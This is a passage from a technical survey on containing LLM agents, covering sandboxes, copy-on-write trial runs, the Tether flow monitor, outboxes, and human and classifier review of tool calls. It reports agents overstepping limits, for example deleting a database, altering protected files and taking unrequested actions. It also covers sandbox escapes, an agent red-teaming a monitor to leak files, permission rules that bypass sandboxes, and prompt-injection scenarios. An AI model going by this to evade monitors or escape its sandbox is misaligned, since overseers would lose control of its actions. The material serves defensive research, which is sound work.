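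In practice, a wrapper can accept a handle from the model and pass the ordinary path or address to the old tool. TACIT works with existing agents through MCP. Its reusable library is about 1,000 lines long, and the wrappers for each of the two τ²-bench domains took a few hundred more. If a wrapper passes a path, what the path points to can still be swapped between the check and the use.

The wrapper protects the invoice only if the agent has no other way to reach the file or the mail system. If the company leaves `run_shell` available, the agent can still read by name any file the service account may read. Hardy warned that adding capabilities to a traditional system could combine the disadvantages of both. TACIT has the same weakness when it lets an agent start an outside program, because the compiler can't check what that program does. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific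 safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

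## What does a sandbox limit when the agent can name anything?

A sandbox can limit which objects a command run through `run_shell` can reach. The agent can still write `/srv/accounts/payroll/march.pdf`, but in the sandbox that file doesn't exist or the operating system refuses to open it. The limit applies when a process tries to reach the object, so nobody has to predict what the model will write or how the shell will expand it.

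Engineers build sandboxes from several mechanisms, each of which works with different information:

| Mechanism | What it can check | What it can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Mount namespace | Which folders exist for the process, and whether it may write to them | Which of the visible files the job needs |
| Landlock | The file the process is about to use, the kind of access, and the port of a TCP connection | Which host is at the other end |
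| seccomp filter | The number of a system call and the values in its registers | The text of a path |
| Virtual machine | Requests to virtual disks, network cards and shared folders | What a program inside is trying to do |
| Network proxy | The hostname, and the request itself if the proxy can decrypt it | What the service will do with the request |

### Files and system calls

A mount namespace gives a group of processes its own view of the file tree. On Linux, the program bubblewrap can start with an empty tree and attach selected folders to it, each read-only or writable. Opening any other path fails as if the file did not exist. Opening a symbolic link to a folder that was not attached also fails, because the kernel follows the link inside the new tree.

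Landlock restricts access to the file tree without changing it. A process can use Landlock to give up rights without an administrator's help, and neither the process nor any program it starts can regain them. A rule covers a folder and everything beneath it. The kernel applies the rule to the file it actually reaches, so swapping in a link after a check doesn't help an attacker.

A seccomp filter restricts which system calls a process may make, but it can't check paths. When a program opens a file, it puts the call's number and arguments in processor registers. The path is too long for a register, so the program passes the memory address where the text begins. The filter receives this address but can't read the text stored there. It therefore can't distinguish Northwind's invoice from a payroll file, though it can block whole kinds of system call, such as those that mount file systems.

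The kernel can also pause a call and refer it to a supervisor, a separate program that can read the text. But if the supervisor then lets the call continue, the kernel reads the memory again, and another thread may have changed the path by then. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that avoids this flaw by leaving file paths to Landlock. For network connections, its supervisor copies the destination once, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the connection itself.

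*Airlock* (2026) describes a similar combination in OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents. OpenShell uses Landlock to restrict file paths and seccomp to send every network request to a supervisor. An outer barrier blocks all other network routes in case a request gets past the first layer.

### Separate kernels and network proxies

A virtual machine gives the agent its own operating system kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't immediately expose the host. gVisor is a middle option that handles a container's system calls in a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program. Wang and Zheng put the start-up time at about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap and similar tools, 100 for Firecracker (a small virtual machine), 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker. These differences matter much more if each command gets a new sandbox than if one sandbox lasts for the whole session.

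A sandbox can control network access by removing every direct connection and leaving only a proxy that runs outside it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox works this way on Linux. The proxy checks the hostname a program requests, but by default it can't read the encrypted traffic that follows. To apply rules to individual URLs on an encrypted site, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and the programs in the sandbox must trust its certificate.

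A hostname can also point to a different machine after it has been checked. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex blocks hostnames that resolve to private addresses, but that this only reduces the risk. Sandlock looks up each permitted hostname once at the start and keeps the result, which prevents a later switch but rules out wildcards such as `*.example.com`.

### A sandbox for the invoice job

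Suppose the company runs all four of the accounts agent's tools in one sandbox and keeps the harness outside. It uses this configuration:

- The file tree contains the system's programs and `/srv/accounts/clients`, all read-only, plus an empty writable folder called `/work`.
- A seccomp filter blocks system calls that mount file systems or inspect other processes.
- The only network route is a proxy that admits the company's mail service.

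| Attempt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/srv/accounts/payroll/march.pdf` | Stopped | The path doesn't exist in the sandbox |
| Follow a symbolic link from `northwind` to the payroll folder | Stopped | The link's target doesn't exist either |
| Delete a client's invoice | Stopped | The folder is read-only |
| Upload the March PDF to `northwind-pay.example` | Stopped | The proxy doesn't admit that host |
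| Read a payroll file that has a hard link in Northwind's folder | Permitted | The file has a name in a permitted folder |
| Email another client's invoice to Northwind | Permitted | Every client's folder is visible |
| Email Northwind's invoice to `billing@northwind-pay.example` | Permitted | The proxy admits the mail service, whoever the recipient is |

The company can prevent the wrong-client mistake by attaching only `clients/northwind` for this request. As with handles, trusted code has to identify the client before the agent reads the saved email. The agent could still pick February's invoice or the wrong recipient.

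The job also combines private files, text from outsiders and a way to send data, which Wang and Zheng identify as the dangerous combination in prompt injection. Sandlock can split such a job into stages with different limits. One stage could read the saved email without network access and pass on only the address, and another could send the PDF without seeing the email. An instruction injected into the email then couldn't use the network, but it could still supply a false address, as in CaMeL, so the second stage would have to check the recipient.

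Sandboxes also don't address actions that are harmless in themselves but nobody requested. Rashidi cites a study that measured such actions at rates of up to 17.1%. Rashidi also found that none of the access control papers in the survey dealt with them.

### What coding agents ship

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven agents. They used July 2026 releases for most of them, but had only a March snapshot of Claude Code. Three of the agents include a sandbox built on the operating system's own features. The defaults below come from the vendors' documentation, including Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*:

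| Agent | Linux | macOS | Windows | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | bubblewrap and seccomp | Seatbelt | Processes with reduced rights | On, with writes limited to the workspace and no network |
| Claude Code | bubblewrap | Seatbelt | None, except inside a Linux subsystem | Off |
| Gemini CLI | Containers, bubblewrap or gVisor | Seatbelt | Processes with reduced rights | Users enable it with a flag or setting |

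Seatbelt is the sandbox framework built into macOS. Gemini CLI can also sandbox individual tools, which Google documents as a separate feature. Google ended Gemini CLI service for consumers in June 2026, but business customers with enterprise licences can still use it.

Three other agents, OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent and Hermes, can run commands in containers, and some also support remote machines. Hermes has no isolation when it runs commands locally. Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode and Pi have no built-in sandbox. Pi's developers deliberately left one out, arguing that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Mistral's *Sandbox environment* describes a sandbox for the company's hosted agent, but not for the command-line program in the study.

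Barbaste and colleagues list OpenClaw as having no sandbox. OpenClaw's packaged documentation describes one that is off by default and, when enabled, uses Docker unless the user chooses otherwise. In a default installation, tools therefore run directly on the host, just as they would if OpenClaw had no sandbox.

The defaults in the table protect better against unwanted changes than unwanted reading. On Linux, Codex mounts the whole disk read-only, then adds writable folders, according to Barbaste and colleagues. Claude Code's sandbox, once enabled, also lets commands read most of the disk, including files that hold passwords and keys. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile restricts writes but allows broad reading and network access.

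Blocking commands from using the network doesn't keep these files confidential, because whatever a command prints still enters the transcript that leaves the machine, as in Roy's project. To prevent this, the company has to block the agent from reading the files. OpenAI and Anthropic both document settings for this, such as a Codex profile that makes chosen files unreadable.

### How permission rules affect the sandbox

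Claude Code checks each tool call against its permission rules before running it, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. As Roy found, the sandbox doesn't cover the built-in file tools. Local MCP servers also run outside it, with the user's full access. If the company provided `read_file` and `send_email` through such a server, the sandbox would not restrict them. To cover everything, Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox.

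A permission rule can also let a command run outside the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run it again without the sandbox. If the user has already allowed that kind of command, it runs again without a prompt. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start. Administrators can prevent the retry by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, and the silent fallback by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true. They should also check the list of excluded commands, which run outside the sandbox even with both settings.

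Codex also links its rules to its sandbox. The rules allow commands to run outside the sandbox, prompt for approval or forbid them, and Li showed that a matching allow rule could switch off a read-only sandbox. An auditor of either product should therefore assume that any allow rule may let commands run outside the sandbox.

Hermes skips its checks for dangerous commands when they run inside a container, unless the container has access to a folder on the host. This is sensible, because a container doesn't protect host files that it can access.

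### The reach an allowlist inherits

When a company permits a host, it also permits whatever that host will do for the agent. The mail service in the invoice example will deliver to any address unless the company makes it reject addresses that aren't in the customer register. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data out, since a program can upload files there as well as download them. A host that handles ordinary work may also accept destructive requests. If the PocketOS agent had been limited to its hosting provider's address, it could still have deleted the database, because it sent the deletion request to that address.

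Some connections can give a sandboxed process access to the host machine. Docker, for example, listens on a local socket, a file through which programs send it requests. A process that can use this socket can have Docker start a container with access to the host's files. Anthropic says allowing the socket effectively grants access to the host system, even if every other rule is strict.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents the agent from copying them. A guide from Docker describes running an agent in a small virtual machine and sending its requests through a proxy, while the key for the model provider stays on the host. The agent can still use the connection for anything the key permits.

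Attaching a folder also exposes everything beneath it. If staff have mounted a network drive inside Northwind's folder, that may include the drive. If the folder is writable, the agent can also leave a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox. Codex therefore makes a project's `.git` folder read-only, and Claude Code protects the files in that folder that can start programs. Neither can protect every build script, since editing scripts is often the agent's job.

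A short list of permitted hosts is easier to review than a long one. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends starting with a small list and keeping each project's additions in its repository, where a colleague can review a new domain before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the company allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones in its own use of Codex.

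### What isolation guarantees

A sandbox's guarantees hold only if certain parts of the system, called the trusted base, work correctly. Wang and Zheng's trusted base consists of the host's kernel, Sandlock's supervisor and the harness that starts it. Their guarantees don't cover kernel flaws, attackers who already have special privileges on the host, deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources, or side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing.

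If the trusted base works and the configuration is correct, the limits hold whatever the model writes. A sandboxed process can't open a file outside the permitted folders or connect directly to a host outside the list. This largely meets Anderson's first two requirements for a reference monitor, because the kernel handles every such access and the process can't alter the rules. It doesn't meet the third, because the Linux kernel is far too large to verify completely. A virtual machine reduces the reliance on the host's kernel, but the trusted base then includes the software that runs the machine and shares folders with it.

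These parts do fail. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported that an agent could leave the local virtual machine of Anthropic's Claude Cowork and reach files across the user's Mac. Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix, though the newest version runs in the cloud by default. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that data could leave Vercel's sandbox despite its list of permitted hosts, and that Vercel had told the researchers it needed time to find a fix.

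Agents may also look for such flaws themselves, as OpenAI's did before the July attack on Hugging Face. Rashidi describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known weaknesses that researchers had put into containers. Researchers have rarely tested different isolation designs on the same benchmark, so there is little evidence on which fails least often.

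## Can a command's effects be observed before they become permanent?

Besides using a sandbox to enforce limits chosen in advance, the harness can use isolation for a trial run. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the files, records what the command does, and then either makes the changes real or discards them. Suppose the accounts agent runs `sh month_end.sh`, a script that renames the month's invoices and writes a summary. The command doesn't show which files the script will touch, but a trial run gives the harness a list of them. The harness can then apply the policy to the files and hosts the command actually used.

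### A disposable layer over the real files

Copying every client folder before each command would be too slow. A copy-on-write layer avoids this by copying a file only when a program first changes it. Linux includes one called OverlayFS, a file system that shows programs a single tree made from two directories. The lower one holds the real files and the upper one starts empty. If the script reads Northwind's March invoice, it gets the real file. If it changes the invoice, OverlayFS puts the changed copy in the upper directory. If it deletes the invoice, OverlayFS puts a marker called a whiteout there, which hides the real file.

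When the script ends, the upper directory holds all the script's file changes. The harness can commit them by moving the new versions into the real folders and deleting whatever the whiteouts hide, or discard them by deleting the upper directory.

On Linux, putting `try` before any command lets the user see the command's effects before they become permanent. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu et al., 2026) gives the example of a cleanup script written by a language model. When a user runs the script from certain folders, one part fails and the rest deletes every file the user has permission to write to. With `try`, the user sees `/home` and `/etc` listed as deleted and can decline the changes.

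The upper directory doesn't show which files the script read, but `try` can record them by running the command under strace, which logs a program's system calls. In the group's tests, five scripts written by a language model took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long under `try` as without it, while short commands run with tracing took up to 8.3 times as long. Setting up the layer accounts for much of the extra time on short commands, and newer designs reduce it. The prototype in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) creates a layer in under 350 microseconds and commits small changes in under a millisecond.

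When `try` commits, it replaces the real file with the new version, so if a colleague corrected the same invoice during the trial run, the commit would overwrite the correction. A harness should therefore check that the real file hasn't changed since the layer copied it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* addresses a related conflict between agents working in parallel layers. The first to commit succeeds, and the system invalidates the others.

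The idea is older than language-model agents. Mbox, an earlier tool from MIT CSAIL, also ran a program on a layered file system, intercepted its system calls, and let the user choose which changes to keep. Both tools were meant for people who want to see what an unfamiliar program does. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to guard against accidents, not malicious programs that can detect it. *Do, or do not. There is no try*, the paper that introduced the tool, warns that `try` allows all network calls. A script could therefore upload the invoice during the trial run, and discarding the layer wouldn't undo the upload.

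### The same upload, allowed once and refused once

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) builds on `try` to monitor agents that run shell commands. Tether runs each command in an OverlayFS layer under strace and sends its network requests to a local proxy, which holds them. It then translates the system calls into a short list of abstract actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and checks each action against a policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether commits the changes. Otherwise, it discards the layer and drops the requests it is still holding.

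In the paper's main example, a company keeps an inventory of its servers in `data/servers.csv`. The inventory must not reach GitHub, but the agent may upload harmless status reports there. The agent runs three commands:

| Command | Abstract action | Decision | Label on the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to `api.github.com` | Upload | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy `data/servers.csv` over `scratch/report.txt` | Copy | Allow | Sensitive |
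| 3. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to `api.github.com` | Upload | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, but Tether can distinguish them because it keeps a label for each file between commands.

Its security state has three parts, written S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩:

- T is the label on everything the agent has read so far.
- P is the agent's privilege level, either user or administrator.
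- σ(r) is the label on the content of a resource r, such as a file or a network host. Tether also labels attributes such as a file's size and location.

The secrecy labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. A second scale separates trusted from untrusted data. As in FIDES, ⊑ means "no more restrictive than" and ⊔ combines two labels into the more restrictive one. Three of Tether's rules for updating the state are:

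read(r): T′ = T ⊔ σ(r)
write(r): σ′(r) = σ(r) ⊔ T
copy(s, d): σ′(d) = σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)

Reading a file puts its content into the agent's conversation, so T rises to at least the file's label. When the agent writes its own text to a file, that text may contain anything the agent has read, so the file's label rises to at least T. Copying moves data from the source s to the destination d without showing it to the model, so T stays the same and the destination takes the source's label. The term loc(d), which is Public here, is the label on the location of the folder that holds d.

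Copying a file over another replaces the destination's label. If the agent later overwrites the report with a public template, the report becomes Public again and the agent can upload it.

The simplified upload rule is:

allow upload(s, h) if σ(s) ⊑ Public, otherwise deny

Here h is the host. This rule would miss an agent that displays the inventory and then types the server names into a request, since the request would contain no file. The complete policy therefore checks both T and the file's label. However, once the agent has displayed the inventory, Tether refuses every later upload to GitHub, including harmless ones. A single label for the whole conversation causes the same problem. The paper's policy has no action for lowering T, though Sistla and colleagues say designers could add one. Labels on files are most useful when data moves from one file to another without the model reading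 it.

### Why reading one file and writing another counts as copying

A trace of system calls shows that a program read one file and then wrote another, but not what it did with the data in between. The program may have sorted, compressed or encrypted it, so comparing the two files wouldn't settle whether one came from the other. Sistla and colleagues note that, in general, nobody can reconstruct the exact flow from system calls. Tether therefore over-approximates by assuming that everything a process has read may be in whatever it writes next.

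For each process, Tether keeps a list of the files it has read. The list passes to later processes along with the data, for example through a pipe. What Tether records depends on the list:

| What the process does | Files it has read | What Tether records |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a file | None | A write, so the file's label rises to at least T |
| Overwrites a file | One | A copy of that file |
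| Overwrites a file | Several | A concatenation, with the combined label of all of them |
| Prints output | One or more | A read of each file, because the agent sees the output |
| Sends a network request | One or more | An upload of each file |

If `month_end.sh` opens a payroll file only to find the pay date and then writes the invoice summary, the summary takes the payroll file's label. This may stop the agent from sending the summary even though it contains nothing confidential. But without the assumption that a program's output may contain data from any file it read, an attacker could remove a label by passing a file through any program that rewrites it.

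Labels also keep the policy short. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, an AWS engine whose rules refer to a log of past events. One Dogwood rule can refuse to upload a file copied directly from the inventory. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then to the report, the policy needs a second rule, and a third copy needs another. With m kinds of copying action, chains of up to k copies need

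m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. Three kinds of action and up to three copies already make 39. A broader Dogwood rule could refuse any file written after a command read the inventory, but it would also block a status report copied from a public template. Tether handles all of these cases with one rule because each copy carries the label along.

### What the proofs cover and what only testing supports

The policy and the rules for updating labels are written in Lean, the proof language that Cedar's developers also used. Sistla and colleagues proved some general properties of the policy language, including that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision, that no added rule can override a required policy, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged.

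They also proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that if the agent starts without Secret data, nothing labelled Secret ever enters its conversation. Another is that Sensitive data can reach only local hosts and a list of application services. The guarantees hold for every sequence of allowed actions, however long. Lean checks every step of the proofs, so using a language model to write them doesn't weaken them.

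The proofs concern abstract actions and take the starting labels as given. If Tether fails to record that a program copied the inventory, the proof remains valid but applies to a list of actions that doesn't match what happened. If nobody has labelled a confidential file, the test policy treats it as Public.

Testing is the only evidence that the translation from system calls to abstract actions is correct. In one test, a fuzzer generated chains of file operations and worked out the correct actions and labels directly. It also turned each chain into a shell script, randomly choosing how to move the data, such as with `cp`, a pipeline, or a system call that transfers data inside the kernel. Tether ran the script, and the fuzzer compared Tether's decision and labels with the correct ones. This test can reveal that Tether misses a way of moving data only if the fuzzer can generate scripts that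 use it.

The group also had an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash try to evade the monitor. The agent had to leak a confidential file in five tasks and alter a protected one in five others. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as the group fixed the gaps the agent had found, including one that involved hard links. This evidence is useful, but it comes from ten tasks and one attacking model. Gemini 3.8 Flash also filtered out any action outside Tether's scope before the monitor received it.

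### Results on recorded sessions

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering on services like those a company might run. The agent does only an ordinary task in the harmless sessions, but also pursues a harmful side task in the adversarial ones. The researchers rebuilt each environment, imitated its outside services as well as they could, and replayed the agent's commands one by one. The policy's rules were the same throughout, but the labels and the permitted files and hosts came from each main task's description.

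| Benchmark | Adversarial sessions blocked | Harmless sessions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Both | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |

Finding no misses in 344 sessions is compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.9%, assuming the sessions are independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the 199 attacks in MonitoringBenchHonest pursue only four side tasks. A recorded agent also can't react to a refusal, whereas a live one could try another way. Even so, a language model that reviewed the same sessions did worse, missing some of the attacks.

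The 74 errors had three causes:

- In 50 sessions, the agent changed a protected file such as `/etc/passwd` although the task hadn't asked for it, for example while installing a package.
- In 17, a command opened a confidential file. A search through the whole disk with `grep -r` does this even if the agent never uses the content.
- In seven, the agent contacted a host that the task hadn't declared.

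Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether was right to flag the first and third groups, and suggest that it could ask the user instead. But installing a package is a normal part of many tasks, so these refusals would still interrupt a company's work. The `grep` errors are harder to avoid, because a trace of system calls can't show whether the agent used what a program read.

The error rate may also be higher in a company's own use. The group developed the policy by running drafts on benchmark sessions and revising the rules until they no longer blocked too much harmless work. The paper doesn't mention holding back separate sessions for the final test. Because attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even at a low error rate. If one session in 1,000 were hostile, an error rate of 4.7% would mean about 47 wrongly blocked sessions for each attack.

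All of these figures cover only "in-scope" sessions, in which every command runs in the foreground and Tether can trace and model every action. The group first excluded sessions it couldn't replay, without saying how many there were. It then reported two further kinds of session that the main test left out:

| Sessions outside the main test | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody would have to understand the content to judge the action | 28.2% | 22.1% |
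| The session uses background processes or databases | 36.3% | 71.5% |

The paper gives these shares only as percentages, without session counts. It is also unclear whether they are shares of all the sessions the group could replay or only of those outside the main test. If they are shares of all replayable sessions, the main test covered 35.5% of MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4% of LinuxArena, so the perfect detection rate would apply to only a small part of the larger benchmark.

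Sistla and colleagues point out that Tether can still intercept the sessions in the second row by refusing every background process and database connection. But they give no error rate for this policy, which would also stop harmless sessions.

### What the tracer can't follow

Tether stops tracing when the main command ends. If `month_end.sh` leaves a process running to send a report at midnight, Tether pauses that process and then ends it or lets it continue unobserved. Refusing such processes is safer, but many development tasks need a server running in the background. A tracer inside the kernel could follow these processes for longer. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes one that uses eBPF, a way to run small checked programs in the Linux kernel, and stores each process's provenance with the kernel's record of that process.

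For a database, the tracer can detect a connection or a change to the database's files, but not which rows a query used. If the agent stores the inventory in one table and status reports in another, Tether has no separate labels for them. It would need to translate queries into abstract actions, as it does for system calls.

Programs can also move data through shared memory or io_uring, a Linux interface for submitting many file operations together. Neither produces the usual read and write calls, so Tether blocks both.

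Encryption hides part of a network request. Tether's prototype can read unencrypted web traffic, but it decrypts encrypted traffic only for the imitation services in the tests. The upload rule depends on the destination and the files a process has read, so it should still work on an encrypted request. But without a proxy that decrypts the traffic, Tether couldn't tell an upload to the company's own GitHub project from one to a stranger's project on the same host.

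Sistla and colleagues also say that tracing with strace slowed their experiments, but they don't report by how much, so their results don't show whether Tether is fast enough for an agent to use all day. They propose replacing strace with a faster tracer, such as one based on eBPF.

### Effects that nobody can discard

Discarding a layer undoes changes to files but not actions on other machines. When a command sends a request, Tether checks everything the command has done up to that point, then forwards the request or drops it. If the command later does something forbidden, Tether can discard its file changes, but the remote server has already acted on any request it forwarded. Tether can't hold every request until the command ends, because the command often needs the reply to continue.

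An email can be held for checking before it is sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as a single transaction. The system makes file changes in a disposable copy and puts outgoing actions in an outbox. It commits the task only if the complete set of actions satisfies the current policy, every outgoing action is still in the outbox, and the file changes are still reversible. In the invoice job, `send_email` would report that the message was queued, and the harness would release it after checking the whole task. That check would also catch a problem that appears only when several steps combine, such as a summary that repeats a password from a log.

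Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a violation. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit, while their adaptations of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers chose the workflows and built the adaptations themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the existing defences perform in practice.

An outbox doesn't help when the agent needs an answer before its next step, for example when it books a trip. *Atomix* (2026) classifies such actions by how reversible they are. An airline may refund a flight hold, a hotel may charge a fee to cancel, and nobody can recall a confirmation email. A reversal may also come too late. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes cases in which a system cancels an action but something that depended on it remains. For example, Northwind may pay a wrong invoice before the accounts agent sends a correction.

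Remote services could make it easier to preview and undo an agent's actions. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that services accept an identifier for each task, reverse everything done under it on request, and let agents work on lightweight private copies of the service's data. The paper notes that most services were built for people, who send fewer requests and rarely need to undo them. Until services add these features, a harness has to check irreversible requests before it sends them.

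### Damage that looks like ordinary work

Someone still has to judge the effects that are observed. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the reports of agents misusing files, built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes until the user commits them. After each command, YoloFS gives the agent a list of changed files and lets it return to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before a program opens a file in a sensitive location.

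The group tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. One formatting tool, for example, also deleted documentation. Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight of the tasks. In the other three, it saw the changes but accepted them as part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The changes still needed the user's approval, but to reject them, the user would have had to recognise a mistake that the agent had missed.

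Tether has the same limit. If the accounts agent is allowed to edit the invoice template, an injected instruction could make it replace the company's bank account number. The trace would show an ordinary write to a permitted file, and no confidential data would go anywhere it shouldn't. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a language model to classify the content of such changes, but any guarantee would then depend on the model classifying them correctly.

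## Can a person or a second model review each call?

To notice that an agent has put the wrong bank account number in an invoice template, a reviewer has to read the change and know what the agent was asked to do. Most harnesses leave this judgement to the user, who approves or refuses a call before it runs, but some now use a second language model.

Either reviewer usually gets the call as the agent wrote it. For `sh month_end.sh`, that is the name of a script, without its contents or the files it will change. For the invoice, it is an address and a path:

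`send_email(to="billing@northwind.example", attachment="/srv/accounts/clients/northwind/2026-03-invoice.pdf")`

The clerk can't tell from this which file the path leads to or where the agent found the address. A better prompt would show both:

| Item | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| File | Northwind's March 2026 invoice, already opened from `/srv/accounts/clients/northwind`, with a preview |
| Recipient | `billing@northwind.example`, which is not in the customer register. The register lists `accounts@northwind.example`. |
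| Source of the address | A saved email from outside the company. Your request gave no address. |
| Expected effect | One email with this PDF leaves the company. You can't recall it. |
| Choices | Send once, send to the registered address instead, or don't send |

The harness can fill in these lines if it opens the file before asking and records where each value came from. The agent shouldn't write them, because it might repeat a false claim from the email. The last two lines follow *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that prompts show whether an action is reversible and let users refuse one action without rejecting the whole approach.

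### How carefully people review

Users approve 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so these figures don't prove that users are careless.

A better test is to plant a request that users ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

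Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so ordinary users may be more careful. But even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half. The decline during a session suggests habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. The decline may also be partly because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

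Developers report similar habits. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code afterwards wouldn't reveal that the agent had read a confidential file.

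People may also become less strict over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which could justify some of the change. The study also covers finished code, which reviewers can take longer to examine than a permission prompt.

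Clearer wording doesn't solve the problem on its own. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. Of the agent's 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Some approvals may have been deliberate, since a user might want the insurance.

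Asking less often didn't make people stricter either. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants blocked those seven 53.9% of the time. A third group set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, which makes the comparison with the other two less reliable.

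Frequent permission prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them.

### How auto mode reviews a call

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a model's decision. Anthropic announced it as the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and calls that match the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode sets aside known rules that would permit almost any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
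2. Edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, because the user can inspect them through version control.
3. A classifier, which is a language model with a fixed set of instructions, reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

Auto mode's classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the call, it reviews the same material again and reasons before answering. It checks the call against more than twenty blocking rules, then a list of exceptions, then the user's request. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Auto mode blocks the cancellation because the job might belong to someone else.

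The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or any tool results. The agent therefore can't use explanations to persuade the classifier to allow a call, and an instruction hidden in an email can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans tool results for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

Under this design, the classifier in the invoice job would receive the clerk's request and the address, but not the saved email, so it couldn't tell whether the agent had copied the address or made it up. It also can't read a script that was already on the disk, though it can read one that the agent wrote earlier in the session.

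After a refusal, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, bring the user back in. Anthropic measured the following error rates:

| Test | First answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by employees: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real calls that went beyond the request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
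| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful calls through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

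The 0.4% rate is per call, so if errors were independent, a session with 100 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block. A false block would usually require only a retry.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. It blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved, and allowed only six that they had refused. Anthropic reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models without auto mode.

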